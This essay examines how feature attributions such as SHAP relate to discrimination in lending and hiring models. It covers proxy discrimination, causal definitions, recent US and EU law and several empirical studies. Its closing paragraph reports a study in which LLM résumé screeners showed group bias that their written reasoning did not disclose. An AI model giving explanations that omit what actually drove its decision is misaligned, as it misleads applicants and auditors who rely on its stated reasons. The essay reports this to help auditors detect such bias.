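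Disparity can be measured as mutual information, the number of bits that a decision reveals about a person's group. With two groups of equal size, it ranges from 0 bits, when decisions are independent of the group, to 1 bit, when they reveal it completely. Two measures use Shapley's formula to divide this total among the features. If the analyst has access to the model, the first measure holds some inputs constant and calculates how much information about the group the output still carries. If not, the second calculates how much information about the group is present both in the decision and in a given set of features.

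Suppose each applicant's scores in two courses are identical, and an admissions formula uses only the first course. The decisions carry half a bit of information about the group. The measure with access to the formula assigns all of it to the first course. The measure without access assigns a quarter of a bit to each course, because the records cannot show which one the formula uses. Dutta and colleagues therefore call the second result a "potential" contribution.

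Potential contributions can also add up to less than the total disparity. The remainder is disparity that the recorded features cannot explain, for example because an admissions officer took gender into account. Measuring this remainder is useful because the other methods assume that the inputs determine the decision.

Both measures can assign part of the disparity to a feature that doesn't differ between the groups. Suppose one score is the sum of ability and group membership, and a second score measures ability alone. If the formula subtracts the second score from the first, the result is group membership. The second score receives a quarter of the one-bit disparity because subtracting it removes ability from the first. Lundberg's method would assign it zero, since its average is the same in both groups.

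Only the measure with access detects discrimination that leaves no gap between the groups' outcomes. The earlier lender, for example, rewards a steady job history in group 1 and penalises it in group 0. Its decisions carry no information about the group, so both potential contributions are zero. The measure with access assigns half a bit to group membership and minus half a bit to job history. Neither measure shows which group benefits, because mutual information has no direction.

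### What happens when a lender acts on a share

A feature's share of the disparity describes the current model, and removing the feature may not reduce the disparity by that amount. Job history accounts for 0.24 of the 0.26 gap in the lending example. If the bank deletes it and refits the model, the new score is $0.38 + 0.26A$, and the gap is still 0.26. Similarly, Dutta and colleagues point out that if a committee dropped the first of the two courses and retrained its formula on the second, the disparity would be exactly the same.

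At the cut-off of 0.71, the possible answers for $A$ are even further apart:

| Role of $A$ in the 80-point gap | Points |
|---|---|
| SHAP share of the gap in approvals | 50 |
| Reduction from randomising the entry for $A$ | 50 |
| Fairness influence function | 0 |
| Reduction from deleting $A$ and refitting | 20 |

A lender that wants to narrow the gap should therefore estimate the effect of the change it is considering, retraining the model if necessary, rather than infer that effect from a chart of each feature's share of the disparity.

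Whether the lender should make that change depends on more than the size of the share. Datta and colleagues call this a normative judgement that varies with the task. They note that many people accept university admissions tests even though the scores may be a proxy for several protected attributes, while some universities have dropped the tests for that reason. In another of their examples, a moving company hires by the ability to lift heavy weights, which is correlated with gender. This ability could account for the company's entire gender gap, and the company might still have a legal defence of business necessity. A bank would find it much harder to defend using the same measurement to set interest rates.

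## Does a weak attribution show that a model does not discriminate?

A weak attribution does not rule out discrimination. It is evidence that a model makes little direct use of the sensitive attribute, but people who call a model discriminatory often mean something else. They may mean that it uses a proxy, that group membership affects scores through a path nobody can justify, or that outcomes are unequal without good reason, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

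| Claim | Evidence it needs | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the attribute directly | The change in score or decision when only the entry for $A$ changes | 0.02 in the score; no decision changes at a cut-off of 0.5 |
| The model uses a proxy | The feature's link to $A$, the model's reliance on it, and the reason it is useful | Job history reveals the group 80 percent of the time and adds 0.40 |
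| Group membership affects scores along an unacceptable route | A causal graph and a judgement about each route | Between 0.02 and 0.26, depending on the graph and the judgement |
| Outcomes are unequal without justification | Results for each group, the lender's reasons and the available alternatives | Gaps of 0.26 in scores and 60 points in approvals |

### Direct use

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses a strict definition of direct use. A decision is biased if changing only the person's protected feature would change it, and a model is biased if it makes even one such decision. By this definition, none of the bank's decisions are biased at a cut-off of 0.5. At 0.71, half of them are, because $A$ decides the outcome for everyone with a steady job history. The SHAP bar for $A$ in the scores is 0.01 at both cut-offs.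 An auditor with access to the model should therefore run each record twice, once with each value of $A$, and count the decisions that change.

Sonna and Grastien then show what this definition misses. In an example from the German credit data, a model classes a male applicant, Yahya, as a good credit risk. The explanation for this result is a minimal list of facts that guarantees the same result for anyone who shares them. It includes his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, that he is single and that he wants to buy a car. Gender is not on the list, but the data contain no single women who wanted a car loan, so the explanation fits only men.

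They also prove that when a feature can reveal the protected one in this way, two models can give the same result for every real person even though only one is biased under the strict definition. The argument depends on who counts as a real person. The rule about single women comes from the records, but single women do buy cars, so the next applicant could be an exception.

### What counts as using a proxy

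Nearly everyone condemns proxy discrimination, but people disagree about what it is. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), Tschantz breaks the existing definitions into seven elements. The table applies them to job history at the bank and to zip code in Grabowicz and colleagues' redlining example, after the lender has deleted race and retrained the model.

| Element | Job history | Zip code |
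|---|---|---|
| The feature can reveal the attribute | Yes | Yes |
| The model uses the feature | Yes | Yes |
| The model does not use the attribute | No, $A$ adds 0.02 | Yes |
| Outcomes differ between the groups | Yes | Yes |
| Using the feature causes the difference | Yes, 0.24 of 0.26 | Yes, all of it |
| The model uses the feature because it reveals the attribute | Barely | Yes |
| The model uses the feature because it lacks the attribute | Barely; deleting $A$ raises the coefficient from 0.40 to 0.412 | Yes; deleting race raises the weight from zero |

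Zip code has all seven elements of the usual description of proxy discrimination, and one of them is that the model does not use race. An attribution of zero for race is therefore no defence against a charge of proxy discrimination.

Job history is a harder case because it reveals group membership and produces most of the gap, but also predicts repayment within each group. The bank would want to use it even if it had nothing to do with $A$. Some legal scholars would not call that proxy discrimination. Tschantz cites Prince and Schwarcz, who reserve the term for features that are useful because they reveal the attribute. One sign that a feature is useful for this reason is that it stops predicting the outcome once the attribute is known.

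Tschantz argues that a feature can correlate with race without being a proxy for it, though other writers call any such feature a proxy. A test for the sickle-cell gene correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is not using it as a stand-in for race. Correlations also depend on the population. The same correlation could be absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. If correlation is enough to make a feature a proxy, an auditor who can choose among populations and measures will find that almost any feature is a proxy for something.

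The last row of the table suggests a more selective test, in which the analyst trains the model with and without the attribute and checks whether the feature's weight changes. A 2007 US Federal Trade Commission report on insurance scores used this test. It can fail when two features are almost interchangeable. If they are exact copies, ridge regression (a method that spreads weight over correlated features) gives each of them half the weight, and gives either one the full weight when the other is missing, so each looks like a proxy for the other.

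Tschantz concludes that no single definition is correct, and that the accusation is more justified the more elements hold and the more strongly they hold. An auditor should therefore report which elements are present. For example, "job history accounts for 0.24 of the gap, and its weight hardly depends on whether the model has access to $A$" is much more informative than "job history is a proxy."

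### Acceptable and unacceptable routes

An auditor who knows how a feature works may still have to decide whether its influence is acceptable. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) formalize this decision in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* by defining a resolving variable as one that the sensitive attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. In their reading of the Berkeley admissions case, department choice is a resolving variable. A model has unresolved discrimination if the attribute can affect its output along a causal path with no resolving variable on it.

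Suppose that group membership alone accounts for the difference in job histories at the bank. If job history is a resolving variable, only the direct effect of 0.02 is unresolved; otherwise, the full 0.26 is. Whether job history counts as a resolving variable is a judgement that no calculation can settle. Someone who thinks employers shut group 0 out of steady work will probably say it doesn't.

Kilbertus and colleagues call this approach sceptical because it treats every path from the attribute as suspect until somebody justifies it. A "benevolent" approach accepts every path except those through a variable the analyst has labelled a proxy. A path through an unlabelled feature can therefore be suspect under the sceptical approach but acceptable under the benevolent one.

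Even if everyone agrees on the labels, data alone cannot generally show whether a model has unresolved discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this by describing two causal graphs that can generate identical data, with an unacceptable path in only one of them. Marginal and conditional SHAP values would be identical too. The bank's score that ignores $A$ is a simple example. If job history is not a resolving variable, this score has unresolved discrimination when group membership affects job history, and none when region of origin explains the whole association. (With extra assumptions about how the data reflect the causal structure, an analyst can sometimes tell such cases apart.)

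Their treatment of proxies leads to a surprising result about attributions. They say that a model is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to a different value, and letting its consequences follow, would leave the distribution of scores unchanged. Suppose that living in a wealthy neighbourhood raises a person's credit rating by 0.5 units, and that a model adds 0.40 to the score for each unit of credit rating. If the model ignores neighbourhood, living in a wealthy one still adds $0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.20$ to a person's score. To cancel this, the model has to give neighbourhood a weight of

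$$\lambda_P = -0.5 \times 0.40 = -0.20.$$

The model with no attribution to neighbourhood discriminates by proxy, while the model with a substantial attribution to it does not. Leaving out the proxy is certain to prevent proxy discrimination only if the proxy does not affect any of the model's other features.

### The law in late 2026

In US law, disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic. A model that lowers applicants' scores because they are women would be an example. Disparate impact means disproportionately harming a group through a practice that looks neutral, without an adequate business reason. A job-history requirement that excludes mostly women could be an example.

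A weak attribution is mainly evidence about disparate treatment, and even there it is not conclusive. A bank that used zip codes to keep out Black applicants would be treating them worse because of race, even though its model would show no attribution to race. Tschantz reports that Prince and Schwarcz classify such intentional use of a proxy as disparate treatment and unintentional use as disparate impact.

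US federal agencies are abandoning disparate impact, following an executive order of April 2025. Credit regulations had recognised it since 1977 as the "effects test", according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by NCLC, a consumer group that opposes the change. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule in April 2026 eliminating the test from 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The bureau had already shifted its focus to direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

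Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that the rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, or state laws. The rule therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991.

Both sides have gone to court. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026 to challenge the new credit rule. Mortgage lenders are trying to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules, which took effect in late 2025. Lee (2026) reports in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules* that the lenders' lawyers call the state's regime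 the most expansive in the country.

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and neither requires intent. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than others in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

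In EU law, direct discrimination covers more than the direct use of a sensitive attribute as an input. In *Dekker* (1990), the European Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. A hiring model with a column for pregnancy and none for sex would have no attribution to sex, but an employer who used it to reject pregnant applicants would still be discriminating directly.

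Where disparate impact or indirect discrimination law applies, the outcome depends largely on whether the disparity can be justified. Tschantz notes that US courts have weakened the business necessity requirement until almost anything that furthers a company's goals satisfies it, and several scholars expect accurate predictive models to qualify. Westreich and Grimmelmann want a stricter standard, under which an employer would have to explain why its model is not merely using other factors as a proxy for race. A low attribution for race would not meet that standard, because it would not show why the other features are useful.

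The overall gap is not always decisive either. In US employment law, a private plaintiff can challenge one practice that disadvantages a group even if the employer's final decisions show no disparity. An employer could therefore be liable for a job-history requirement even if a preference for homeowners cancelled the requirement's effect on the gap.

### Starting from reliance or from outcomes

Reliance on a sensitive attribute matters because a gap between groups is not always wrongful, as the sickle-cell test shows, and because a rule against gaps can encourage companies to use the attribute. The Federal Trade Commission made a version of the second argument when it abandoned disparate impact. It believes disparate impact cases effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

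In the lending example, for instance, the bank could equalise average scores by subtracting 0.24 from the scores of group 1 members instead of adding 0.02, but two people with the same job history would then get very different scores because they belonged to different groups.

But a company can often reduce a gap without using the attribute. The health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied selected far more Black patients once it predicted illness instead of cost, although neither version used race as an input. The Commission's argument therefore applies to only some remedies for a disparity.

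One argument for starting from outcomes is that a proxy can cause the same harm that a ban on using the attribute was meant to prevent. An applicant denied a loan because of a zip code is no better off than one denied because of race. The original health algorithm would have passed a check for reliance on race. Outcomes are also easier for outsiders to check. A regulator can compare approval rates using a lender's records, but computing an attribution requires access to the model, and proving intent usually requires internal documents.

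Some writers think using a sensitive attribute directly is morally different from using a proxy for it. Tschantz describes Alexander and Cole's view that openly using the attribute reinforces contempt for the group, while using a hidden and accurate proxy does not. They admit that this defence is unstable, because someone will eventually notice the proxy. The defence could also give companies a reason not to examine their own models.

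An audit should begin with outcomes, whatever one thinks makes discrimination wrong. An auditor who finds a large gap between groups has reason to ask what produces it and whether those reasons are good enough, and the model's reliance on the sensitive attribute is part of the answer. An auditor who begins with reliance and stops when it is low never asks those questions. Starting with outcomes can miss a model that uses the attribute to hide or offset a gap, so reliance is worth checking even when the gap is small.

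### Do attributions detect bias in practice?

Attributions and disparities sometimes move together. In *Measuring Unfairness through Game-Theoretic Interpretability*, Cesaro and Cozman (2019) trained three kinds of model on four data sets: the 1994 census, COMPAS, German credit and credit-card defaults in Taiwan. They trained each model once before and once after reweighing the records. Reweighing weakens the link between group and outcome by giving more weight to combinations of the two that are rarer than they would be if group and outcome were independent.

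They measured the difference between the groups' average SHAP values for the sensitive attribute. When reweighing narrowed the difference in approval rates among people with a good outcome (the measure behind equality of opportunity), the SHAP difference tended to narrow too. It was much less closely related to the ratio of the groups' overall approval rates. This would be expected if the other features account for much of the overall disparity, since comparing people with the same true outcome removes some of the group differences in those features.

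The experiment only weakly supports using SHAP as a bias detector. Reweighing acts on the link between the attribute and the outcome, so it is likely to change both the model's use of the attribute and its disparity. Seeing both change does not show that a model with a low attribution has a small disparity. COMPAS was an exception, because the importance of race increased after reweighing.

In a logistic regression on the census data, race ranked only 17th before reweighing and dropped out of the top 20 afterwards. But the SHAP values for race had changed direction, so the model now favoured people who were not white, which a ranking based on absolute values could not show.

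In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) provide a more informative comparison. They trained random forests to predict high incomes using 1994 census data and 2023 survey data from California and Louisiana. They explained the predictions for up to 100 people per group with SHAP and LIME, then compared the average attribution of sex for men and women whom the model had classed as high earners. They also retrained the models without sex as an input.

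| | 1994 census | California | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male–female gap in high-income predictions | 0.165 | 0.108 | 0.256 |
| Male–female difference in SHAP values for sex | 0.014 | 0.076 | 0.194 |
| Male–female difference in LIME values for sex | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.216 |
| Gap after retraining without sex | 0.152 | 0.064 | 0.129 |
| Reduction in the gap | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.127 |

Louisiana had both a large SHAP difference and a large gap. In the 1994 data, the gap was more than ten times the SHAP difference. California had a smaller gap than the 1994 data but a SHAP difference over five times as large, so ranking the three models by SHAP would have put them in the wrong order.

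The SHAP differences do follow the last row closely. When the researchers removed sex, the gap shrank least in the model with the smallest SHAP difference and most in the model with the largest. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and the SHAP values cover only predicted high earners, but the pattern is consistent with SHAP measuring reliance. The low value in the 1994 data was a correct sign that removing sex would do little to reduce the gap, but not evidence that men and women got similar predictions.

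LIME happened to put the three gaps in the right order. A third method, DiCE, gave a different result from SHAP on which model depended most on sex. DiCE finds small changes to a person's record that would reverse the prediction. Among people predicted to have low incomes in the 1994 data, it changed sex 43 percentage points more often for women than for men, compared with 10 points in California and 16 in Louisiana. Auditors using different methods could easily reach different conclusions.

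Papanikou and colleagues conclude that when a model's outcomes are unequal, its explanations show similar signs of unfairness. Their results for 1994 support this across all the features, since marital status and relationship were prominent and gained influence when sex was removed from the inputs. The conclusion is much less convincing based on the SHAP value for sex alone. They also warn that people can deliberately manipulate explanations to conceal a model's biases.

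### What people notice

Readers can fail to recognise a proxy even when an explanation correctly identifies it. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 350 people in the United States who judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers took applicant profiles from the lending site Prosper, added an invented gender or university to each, and then trained models that were biased against women, either directly through gender or indirectly through attendance at a women's college.

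Each participant judged ten applicants with the help of one model's predictions. The model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed. The researchers then told everyone that the model's approval rate for women was less than 80 percent of its rate for men. Some of those who had seen the applicants' universities also learned which ones had mostly female students. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

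Participants rated the model's fairness from 1 to 5. The researchers also divided each participant's approval rate for women by their approval rate for men. In this setting, a higher ratio means more equal decisions.

| Bias and comparison | Change in fairness rating | Change in approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gender: explanations instead of none | −0.89 | −0.13 |
| College: explanations instead of none | +0.11 (not significant) | −0.10 |
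| College: both disclosures, without explanations | −0.42 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| College: both disclosures, with explanations | −0.66 | +0.16 |
| College: explanations and both disclosures instead of neither | −0.46 | +0.03 (not significant) |

A lower rating means that participants recognised the bias better. Explanations helped them considerably when the chart showed gender, but did not help when the bias came through colleges. The college charts were accurate, but readers had to know that a college was for women and see why that mattered. Some participants treated the model's penalty as information about the college's quality, and one wrote that an applicant "didn't go to a good college."

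Explanations also made decisions less equal in both cases. Participants' approval rate for women was 13 percentage points lower when they saw the gender charts and 7 points lower when they saw the college charts. So people who noticed the gender bias did not reliably correct it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that an explanation may help people rationalise a biased prediction instead of questioning it.

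Disclosing the disparity and the link between colleges and gender raised approvals of women by 10 points among participants with college charts. But this mostly undid the harm from the charts. Participants who had explanations and both disclosures did not make significantly more equal decisions than those who had no explanations or disclosures.

The participants were members of the public, not loan officers. The researchers had built in a single strong proxy, while real models often have many weak ones, which would probably be harder to recognise. The disclosures also came halfway through, so some of the change may reflect participants' new awareness that fairness was the subject. Still, the results suggest that a feature chart published for a fairness audit should appear beside the group disparity and each feature's association with the sensitive attribute.

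A language model's written explanation may be more persuasive than a chart, but it can still leave out factors that affected the decision. A model that screens résumés might reject someone because of a name or similar signal and write only about experience. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested several commercial and open models on hiring decisions. When they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between racial or gender groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models could also infer a candidate's group from clues such as college affiliations, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias. An auditor can look for such bias by changing only the name or the college on a résumé and comparing the decisions.
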